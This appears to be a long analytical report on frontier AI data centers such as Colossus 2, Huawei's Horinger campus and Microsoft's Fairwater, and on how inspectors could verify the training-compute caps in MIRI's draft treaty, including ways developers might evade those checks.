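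SpaceXAI generates electricity at a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends it to the data center over power lines, according to Cleanview. Anyone who looked only at the data center's buildings would have missed its main power supply.

Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, ranked it second, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's hub ranked Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. The increase of 300 megawatts and 363,000 H100-equivalents is about half of what Epoch AI had projected for the third building. Part of that building may have opened early, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimate for the older buildings.

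### Construction times

When Epoch AI launched the hub, it estimated that data centers would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power. The one-year figure was SpaceXAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The site actually took up to fifteen and a half months, if its facility power is estimated by multiplying its IT power by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual factor for cooling and electrical losses.

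Epoch AI also forecast when several sites would pass a gigawatt of facility power. Its later estimates make it possible to check four of these forecasts:

| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Between April and mid-June 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Apparently still below a gigawatt in late November 2026 |
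| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | Between September and November 2026 |

All four sites were late, most by a few months. Epoch AI forecast the computing capacity of Colossus 2 more accurately. It expected 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site had slightly more by late November.

These dates are uncertain. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but the detailed ones needed to recognize cooling equipment are sporadic. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and assumes a later start if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. Companies also differ on whether "operational" means that the site draws power or that the chips are online.

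An error of a few months matters little for a construction moratorium. For a cap or pause, the useful figure is the warning time between the first visible work and the first working chips. This was about sixteen months at Abilene but less than eight at Colossus 2, probably in part because SpaceXAI started with an existing building. A developer who converted a warehouse and installed the cooling equipment last could leave inspectors even less time.

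### Coverage

The hub started with 13 US sites, which had about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent. The 46 percent figure given earlier is from early December, when the hub had around 99 sites. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the sites' capacity with its separate estimate of all AI chips sold. That estimate is so uncertain that the hub could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to most of the world's AI compute.

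Much of the missing compute is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI has not prioritized. With some exceptions, it leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and those planned for less than roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, though it includes smaller sites outside the United States. It looked for the largest sites first and thinks it is unlikely to have missed many bigger ones, according to a copy of its analysis published as *Largest AI Data Center*.

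The smaller sites still matter for a training cap. A site just under 100 megawatts with recent chips could have about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. The hub is therefore good for finding sites where a developer could train a model far larger than today's, but its coverage of sites that could repeat a recent frontier run is much less complete.

The owners and users of many sites the tracker covers are also uncertain. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, an independent presentation of the tracker's data, explains that Epoch AI marks owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as a speculative user, even though the site is well measured.

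### Huawei's Horinger campus

Most of the hub's sites are in the United States, where companies file permits and publish many details about their projects. China is a harder test of what outsiders can see. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) covers a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer.

Cottier and Bye attribute up to 286 megawatts of the campus's IT power capacity to AI. Only two of its three zones have cooling dense enough for AI work. Huawei's documents also mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* says Epoch AI compared its estimate with other equipment on the site. The estimate falls between the capacity of the backup generators, 230 megawatts, and that of the substation, 304 megawatts.

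Epoch AI looked for signs of activity to decide when each building had started operating. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, which can leave colored traces around a spinning fan. *Huawei Horinger* reports such traces at the first building in June 2025, twenty months after land clearing began. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but there was no water vapor above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count it as operating. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August.

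The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales and assumed that about 76 percent of the server racks were occupied, the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area. On these assumptions, the three buildings had 170 megawatts of IT power in use and about 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. If every rack were full, the total would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents, but the cooling towers would look the same.

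This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, but Colossus 2 had reached about 14 times its capacity in June. Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much IT power, and its chips delivered about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 had passed ten times that number in November 2026.

Cottier and Bye blame US export controls for Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency, and note that energy in China is abundant. Tom's Hardware also describes chips as the bottleneck. It reports that China's most advanced stable chip production line is running at over 93 percent of capacity and that high-bandwidth memory is scarce, so builders can put up a one-gigawatt shell much faster than manufacturers can produce the chips for it. This makes estimates based on cooling equipment less reliable, because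 a finished data center may be partly empty.

Observing one campus also doesn't show how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 3 percent of that. Two analysts reached nearly the same total independently, one by counting the supply of chips and the other by estimating how much compute Chinese models need. They trust it only to within an order of magnitude, partly because outsiders don't know how many chips smugglers have brought in or how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

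It is not the largest Chinese site in the hub. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI also tracks an Alibaba site at Zhangbei, which it estimates has about 130,000. Together, the three sites have about 12 percent of ChinaTalk's total, a far smaller share than the hub covers worldwide. The comparison is rough because ChinaTalk includes compute that Chinese companies use in other countries.

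Some Chinese data centers are also harder to recognize. Operators often enclose their substations in a building, which removes one of the usual visual clues. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou province, looks like a European town with a clock tower and a many-arched bridge. Newer cooling designs may add to the difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a site in Ulanqab where all the servers share one water loop and the operator needs no conventional central chiller plant. The heat still has to leave the buildings, but a model fitted to existing cooling products could give a wrong estimate of how much.

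The method seems to work about as well in China for measuring a known building and dating its opening, but it works less well for finding sites and counting chips. At Horinger, Epoch AI had no equivalent of the SpaceX filing and instead used an occupancy rate that could be wrong for any particular building. A treaty that required both countries to declare their sites and chips would help most with these gaps, because inspectors could use images to check a declaration instead of starting from rumors.

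### Training or serving users

Even much better satellite images would not show whether a site is training a model or serving users. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. In a satellite image from June 15, Epoch AI found no major changes since February apart from some solar panels next to the facility, and the site's estimated power and capacity stayed the same.

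Three companies use Colossus 2: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Each could be training models, running experiments or serving customers, and the split could change from day to day. Even a site with a single user may run many workloads at once, so its total capacity is a poor estimate of the size of its largest training run.

A planned DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia could mislead an observer in the other direction, because from above it would look like a likely site for frontier training. The Chinese developer intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there and eventually wants the site to draw power on a gigawatt scale. But people familiar with the project say the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. An inspector with only satellite images could neither confirm this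 nor tell if DeepSeek later started training there.

Satellite images could support a claim that a developer had paused training if they showed that the cooling fans at all its sites had stopped, but in practice the fans would keep running because the developer would still be serving users. To check a pause or a cap, inspectors would need access to the chips or to reliable records of their use, which MIRI's draft treaty tries to provide.

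## MIRI's draft treaty: a training cap applied to gigawatt sites

MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. In November 2025, its technical governance team published a draft treaty meant to prevent this. The draft includes a wider range of controls than any of the seven other proposals Koopmanschap and Barten examined. The Colossus 2 data center grew more than fivefold over the following year, so inspectors would now face much larger sites than when MIRI wrote the draft.

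### What the treaty would restrict

Scher and colleagues divide training runs by the total FLOP they use:

- Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need neither.

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is any further training after a model's initial training, including post-training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many are free to download. Governments could not realistically stop people from using these models, but they could try to stop large modifications.

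The main cap is far below the compute used in current frontier training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took three times the cap to train, and a recent frontier run takes about a hundred times the cap. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The treaty would also require any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Chips count as a group if they share a location or if a fast network connects them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Even at 8-bit speed and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

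Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and continue to run existing models for users. Small clusters might have to move into larger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely.

### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Each government would enforce the rules on its own companies. The United States and China would also use their intelligence agencies to check each other's compliance independently.

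A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first submit its training code, its data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve in writing, so an inspector from either country could block a medium-sized run in the other. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) described an earlier version that gave more of this work to a single international agency.

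The treaty would be hard to enforce against its two most important members, the United States and China, because its Executive Council could act only by consensus. A country that suspected there was a secret data center in another could request a challenge inspection. If the council approved the request, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, but the United States and China could each block approval of inspections on their own territory. Each could also block penalties against itself.

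That leaves the threat of action by the other side. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. The council would review these actions but would not have to approve them in advance. This threat may not be credible between two nuclear powers.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove its larger chip clusters from its territory or destroy them. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a reason to expect problems with withdrawal. They mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters, but the draft does not require them.

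### Half an hour to the cap

Consider a site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly smaller than Colossus 2 in late November 2026. Suppose each H100-equivalent has a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and the site reaches 40 percent utilization:

1.4 × 10^6 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s

10^24 FLOP ÷ 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s ≈ 1,790 seconds, or about half an hour

The speed is roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 8-bit speed and 50 percent utilization that Scher and colleagues use in their estimates, the site would need only 12 minutes.

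The least realistic assumption is that all the chips work on the same run. Each training step depends on the one before it, so a developer could not efficiently spread such a small run over 1.4 million chips. But the developer could finish the run in about two days on one percent of the site while using the other 99 percent to serve users.

Satellite images can show that such a site exists, but enforcing the cap depends almost entirely on verifying the site's workloads. In 90 days the site could perform about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for more than 4,000 training runs at the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Even if inspectors could account for 99.9 percent of that computing, the remainder would be enough for four such runs.

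A higher cap would be much easier to check. The table applies the same assumptions to other caps, including two from proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared with MIRI's. The last column is for a facility near the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Where the number comes from | Time at the 1.4-million site | Share of the site's 90-day capacity | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents |
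|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's cap | 30 minutes | 0.023% | 3 days |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap | 5 hours | 0.23% | 29 days |
| 10^26 | A recent frontier run | 2 days | 2.3% | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 | Cap in *Keep the Future Human* | 3 weeks | 23% | 8 years |

With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could lose track of a fifth of the site's computing and still rule out a violation in that period. They would also have much less reason to worry about small hidden facilities.

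Another objection to the low cap is that developers have trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so a limit below all of them gives up benefits for an uncertain gain in safety. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also want a margin for better algorithms. Their argument is reasonable if the danger is extinction, but it doesn't make the lower cap easier to verify.

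Large sites also leave less time to respond to an open violation. If a government expelled the inspectors from the 1.4-million site, it could complete a run of recent frontier size in about two days. The draft's dispute procedure is slower than that, giving a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Other members could skip the procedure in an emergency, and a single run of that size would not necessarily produce anything catastrophic.

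Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would lose the benefits of current AI. They note that chips are easier to disable when they are in a few known places. The buildout has made a violation faster to carry out, but also easier to stop if someone is willing to cut the power.

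### Counting chips and watching people

Inspectors could begin with an inventory, because the draft gives countries 120 days to register the location, type, number and network connections of all chips in clusters above the limit, with serial numbers where available. Countries would have to update the register every 90 days and get permission before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

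*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location remotely by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the signal delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. But a chip identifies itself with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

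Under an appendix to the draft, inspectors would register the largest clusters first: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the smallest in the second year. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The schedule is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text, and it cannot prevent the very largest sites from reaching the cap, which they could do within the first hour.

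Staff are another source of information that requires little new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls whistleblower programs ready to implement, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. A secret run on one percent of a site might involve only a few people, so whistleblowing probably works better against large projects.

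### Checking what the chips do

An inventory shows what a site could do, but not what it actually does, so the operator would also log every workload. Inspectors would check that the log is accurate and accounts for nearly all the available chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting.

One way to check the log is to repeat parts of it. The operator saves the state of a program at regular intervals, and inspectors pick some segments at random, run them again and compare the results. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance of catching at least one with n checks is:

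1 − (1 − f)^n

At the 1.4-million site, a single run of 10^24 FLOP hidden in 90 days of logs would make about 0.023 percent of the segments false. Inspectors would have to repeat about 13,000 segments for a 95 percent chance of catching it, assuming equal segments and a test that never fails. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to repeat only 12. Repeating 13,000 segments could be feasible because the segments can be short.

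Choosing where to repeat the logged computations is harder. The logs contain model weights and training data that companies and governments want to keep secret, so both sides would have to trust the data center that does the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that researchers still need tests to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial check.

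Power meters could show whether the logged workloads add up to the site's total activity. But a meter with just a 1 percent error could miss more than 40 runs at the cap every quarter, even if power corresponded exactly to computing. Power use also doesn't reliably reveal the type of workload when the operator is trying to disguise it. Inspectors could identify workloads better if they had temporary access to the code, because they could then record what known workloads look like.

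Network taps would give more detail. They intercept the data that chips send to each other, and a secure device then compares it with the declared workload. Some versions would work with existing chips, but the strongest ones need redesigned equipment around the chips.

Inspectors could also limit the network between chips. In a large training run, groups of chips process different data and constantly exchange the resulting changes to the model, while groups that serve users exchange very little. Scher therefore proposes dividing a site into small groups of chips with slow connections between them, so that each group can serve users but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this is probably possible with minor changes to existing technology and without access to any code. Better methods for training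 over slow networks would make the limit less effective.

Security features inside the chips could provide the most precise records, but they would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Scher and colleagues expect sufficiently secure features to take two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two years. A separate secure processor attached to each chip might be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one such design would take less than two years to develop and test.

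| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory, inspectors and cameras | Available now, given access | Do not show what running chips compute |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Small groups can keep secrets |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Training methods may adapt |
| Power measurement | Needs development | Too imprecise for a low cap |
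| Network taps | Need development | Strongest versions need new equipment |
| Repeating declared workloads | Needs a data center both sides trust | Operators may fake workloads |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Under two years for one design, plus installation | Tampering by the owner |
| Security features inside chips | Two to five years, plus installation | Tampering by the owner |

Researchers disagree somewhat about how ready verification methods are. Scher and colleagues call verification practical, though Scher said in his talk that research on checking workloads is at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds plausible solutions to every problem it identifies, but predicts that violators could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a combination of these methods sufficient for known facilities,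 partly because inspectors could always shut a facility down completely.

As a last resort, the draft requires chips to be switched off whenever inspectors cannot get enough assurance about their use. With today's methods, inspectors can verify that a chip is off but cannot yet reliably verify that a running chip is not training. If the treaty took effect soon and inspectors applied this rule strictly, many gigawatt sites might have to stop serving users as well. Keeping the connections between groups of chips slow seems the most promising way to avoid this in the near term.

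### When serving looks like training

Even perfect records would not settle which computation counts as training, because training increasingly involves the same computation as serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference, as it does when answering a customer, to produce many attempts at a task such as writing a mathematical proof or a piece of software. A grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make successful ones more likely.

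Generating attempts can take up most of the compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token (a word or part of a word) and about 6 FLOP per parameter to train on one. If a developer produces ten attempts for every one it trains on, the model uses 20 FLOP per parameter on output and 6 on training for each token it trains on, so about 77 percent of the computing looks like ordinary use by customers.

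Slow networks would not prevent this, because text takes up little space. A model with 100 billion parameters could produce about 500 billion tokens with 10^23 FLOP. At four bytes per token, that is 2 terabytes. The draft treats separate groups of chips as a single cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second, and a connection at that speed could carry the text in 11 minutes. Sending a new version of the model back to the chips, at one byte per parameter, would take about half a minute.

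Frequent changes to a model's weights could be a sign of reinforcement learning, which usually updates them often, while a service can use the same weights for weeks. Inspectors could therefore require notice of every change. A developer could get around this by collecting a large amount of output from one version and training on it later at another site. Inspectors at the first site would then see a model with fixed weights producing text, and would have to find out who had asked for it and why.

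The draft's low monitoring threshold, 10^22 FLOP, helps here. If the whole process in this example used 10^23 FLOP, the part that changes the weights would use about 2.3 × 10^22, so the developer would still need approval for that part even if inspectors had missed the rest.

The draft is less clear about which operations count toward the limit. Its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, which presumably covers the operations a model uses to generate attempts during that training. But a company might also train on answers that its model originally produced for customers. Counting the operations behind those answers could turn an ordinary service into part of a training run after the fact, while excluding them could let developers label much of their training as serving customers.

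The checks in the 2025 reports don't fully address this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on initial training and says that future agreements may need to focus on post-training or inference instead. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring inference could become necessary if models can do AI research on their own. They did not think the models of August 2025 were clearly capable of that, but warned that verification would get harder the longer governments waited.

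### Better algorithms and a ban on research

Better algorithms could weaken the cap quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one H100-equivalent within three years.

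Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same research. Inspectors might have little warning of another such invention.

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. To verify compliance, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

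But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new algorithm, and no satellite or chip register would reveal it. Scher considers this one of the plan's weak points. The treaty therefore depends partly on monitoring that the buildout doesn't make easier.

### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly for decades. In that time, a change of government might lead a country to withdraw or start a secret project. Restrictions on AI research could also slow the AI safety work that the halt is supposed to make time for. For these reasons, some people who favor slowing AI development object that the draft has no real exit plan.

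The draft names some conditions for lifting the restrictions. They may include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. A single, globally monitored project might then proceed cautiously. Member countries would review the treaty every three years.

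These conditions are general, and the draft includes no tests for deciding when they have been met, so in practice the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to end it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether safety research needs more capable models. If such models could safely do much of the research, a halt at 10^24 FLOP would block the fastest way to finish the work needed to lift it. Scher and colleagues doubt that they could, because they think AI systems capable of solving the hard problems might already be too dangerous to trust. They call relying on such systems an irresponsible gamble.

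The length of the halt matters more to owners of gigawatt sites than the exact conditions. AI chips typically last a few years, so a halt of decades would outlast every chip now installed. Owners would have to earn back their investment from inference and the smaller training runs the treaty permits.

### Leverage and political will

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about restraint in general than about any particular international plan. He sees the concentrated chip supply chain as significant leverage. He also thinks political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and he points out that governments have made efforts on this scale before.

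He questions the common belief that rival countries must race whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does and 10 percent if both hold back. If the rival races, the country has a strong reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so the country may well prefer to hold back too. Both countries racing and both holding back can each be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other.

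Verification could influence those expectations even if it weren't good enough to enforce MIRI's cap. A rival's greatest fear is presumably a project far larger than today's frontier runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use nearly a quarter of the 1.4-million site's capacity for 90 days, which even fairly crude records should reveal. Countries might therefore reassure each other about the most dangerous projects well before they could rule out every run of 10^24 FLOP.

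Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power. MIRI's draft does this by giving two governments a veto over medium-sized training runs in every member country. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone did. They also suggest limits on what inspectors may do with the information they collect, but these would not reduce the two governments' formal power.

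The political will for the full treaty is missing, so Scher and colleagues outline a gradual approach. The United States and China would start by tracking chips and making limited declarations, then tell each other about data center locations and large training runs, and only later negotiate a cap. Gigawatt sites could keep operating as they do now during the early steps.

Carlsmith likewise argues for "building the brakes" before anyone decides to use them. Work on workload verification would have to start years in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists trusted data centers and secure processors for existing chips among the projects that need an early start. If governments waited until a crisis created the political will, they could still send inspectors to every known gigawatt site, but the inspectors would have few reliable ways to tell what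 the chips were computing.

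## Microsoft's Fairwater: one training run across linked sites

Microsoft has built two large data centers, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, that it wants to use as a single computer. It calls the design Fairwater. MIRI's draft treaty would send inspectors to individual facilities, but inspectors at either site would see only part of a training run that used both.

### The two sites

The Wisconsin site is in Mount Pleasant, where the electronics manufacturer Foxconn once planned a factory. According to Microsoft (2026), its first facility started up in April 2026 and was fully operational by June. The Atlanta site, in Fayetteville, Georgia, began operating in October 2025. Microsoft rents the site from the developer QTS but owns the chips.

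The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, both updated in July 2026:

| | Wisconsin | Atlanta | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings in use | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| IT power (MW) | 369 | 636 | 1,005 |
| H100-equivalents | 446,000 | 769,000 | 1,215,000 |
| Capital cost | $14.0 billion | $24.1 billion | $38.1 billion |
| Projected IT power in 2028 (MW) | 2,263 | 636 | 2,899 |

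Together, the two sites just reach a gigawatt of IT power, which neither does alone, and they have more computing capacity than Abilene. Microsoft put the Wisconsin site at 337.6 megawatts, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate, according to CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that Wisconsin had the world's most powerful supercomputer, but Epoch AI's estimates put both Atlanta and Colossus 2 well ahead of the Wisconsin site. Epoch AI expects a second building to open in Wisconsin in February 2027, while Microsoft gives 2028 for its second facility there.

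Microsoft packs the chips at each site as densely as it can. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of up to 72 Nvidia chips that draw about 140 kilowatts each, in two-story buildings that keep the cables short. A single network connects all the chips at a site. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the second site roughly 700 miles from the first, which is somewhat surprising because Microsoft calls the speed of light a key bottleneck.

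### Training one model across both

A dedicated fiber-optic network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN (wide area network), connects the two sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier. The network also connects older AI supercomputers, and Microsoft plans to add more Fairwater sites.

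Microsoft says it wants to train single models across linked sites. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, said that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job." Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, said that training now needs several data centers, and that nobody had faced the problem of training across regions before because nobody had reached this scale.

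Microsoft's two accounts describe what the network is for, but neither names a model that a developer has trained across Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft also describes a looser use of the network, in which it assigns different kinds of work to whichever site has free chips. One site might train a model while another produces synthetic data for it. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Microsoft likely users of both sites but doesn't know how they divide the work.

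Google has gone further in practice. *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models, says that Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, across multiple data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that Google also trained a later generation across multiple data centers, using several groups of 8,960 chips each. In both cases, the groups of chips stayed synchronized by combining their results before continuing.

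The arrangement seems to have worked well. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a "goodput" of 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, meaning the system lost about 7 percent of its potential progress to errors and failures. The first Gemini generation reached 97 percent on a smaller scale.

But the data centers Google used for Gemini 2.5 may have been close together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the buildings as nearby. Epoch AI's database usually counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so what Google calls a run across "multiple data centers" could be a run at a single site by Epoch AI's definition.

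Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across several data centers, and note that the exact distances between the sites are not public. Their example of a model trained in one place is xAI's Grok 3. The premise that frontier training happens in single places was therefore out of date before Fairwater opened, though the earlier sites may have been only a few kilometers apart.

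### Why developers link sites

Microsoft spreads training across sites mainly because of power. It says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, and that it had to spread the work to where land and electricity were available.

Epoch AI looked for places in the eastern United States where existing gas plants had spare capacity. The best location had about 800 megawatts, so a developer that wanted several gigawatts quickly would have to use more than one. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work." Large grid connections can take years, and utilities are wary of building power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. They can more easily find replacement customers for several smaller loads.

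Linking sites also adds equipment that can fail and requires the developer to get permits in several places. A future training method might need faster communication than a long-distance network can provide. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to link sites only when they have no better option. Microsoft is linking sites and also building a campus in Wisconsin with the largest planned capacity of any site in Epoch AI's database.

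### How distance limits training

Two sites can train one model together using data parallelism. Each site has a full copy of the model and processes different data, and after every batch the sites exchange and average their updates to the weights.

If one site is late, the other has to wait. The time for an exchange has two parts:

time per exchange ≈ signal delay + size of the update ÷ bandwidth

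The signal delay depends on distance, and better equipment cannot make light travel faster through the fiber. Light covers a kilometer of fiber in about 5 microseconds, so a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta, and at least 11 milliseconds for the round trip.

The second part, the time to send the data, depends on the size of the model and the capacity of the cable. At 16 bits per weight, an update to a model with a trillion weights is 16 terabits. Sending it would take about 27 minutes over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second. Companies use dedicated fiber because it can be far faster: a link with the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, 200 terabits per second, would take 0.08 seconds.

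The delay matters more when the sites exchange updates more often. A developer can process more data between exchanges, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improves each update very little. Epoch AI analyzed an extreme case, a 100-day run on 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion weights and need about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. With a link of 6,000 terabits per second, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take less than 5 percent longer.

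The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. These figures are calculated, and nobody has tried a run of that size. But Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, nearly the distance between the Fairwater sites.

Other ways of dividing the work are much more sensitive to distance. If chips share the calculations within a single step, they have to exchange results many times to finish it, and a delay of 11 milliseconds each time would soon add up. For Gemini Ultra, Google kept this kind of exchange within groups of closely connected chips and used data parallelism between the groups. Packing many chips into each site is therefore still useful when a developer links sites together.

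Researchers are also trying to make exchanges less frequent. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centers with less bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one test in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions matched the quality of single-site training on standard benchmarks. That model is much smaller than frontier models, and Douillard says that training today's best models still traditionally depends on keeping chips in near-perfect synchronization.

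### Large sites, medium clusters and volunteers

People often use the same term for very different ways of training across multiple sites. Epoch AI, for example, has used "decentralized training" both for a company's linked gigawatt campuses and for volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed training" when one organization coordinates distant groups of chips, and "decentralized training" when a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge.

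Their distinction is about control, so it puts a few enormous campuses in the same category as many medium-sized clusters. For monitoring, the size of each site matters as well:

| Arrangement | Known use | Finding the chips | Stopping the run |
|---|---|---|---|
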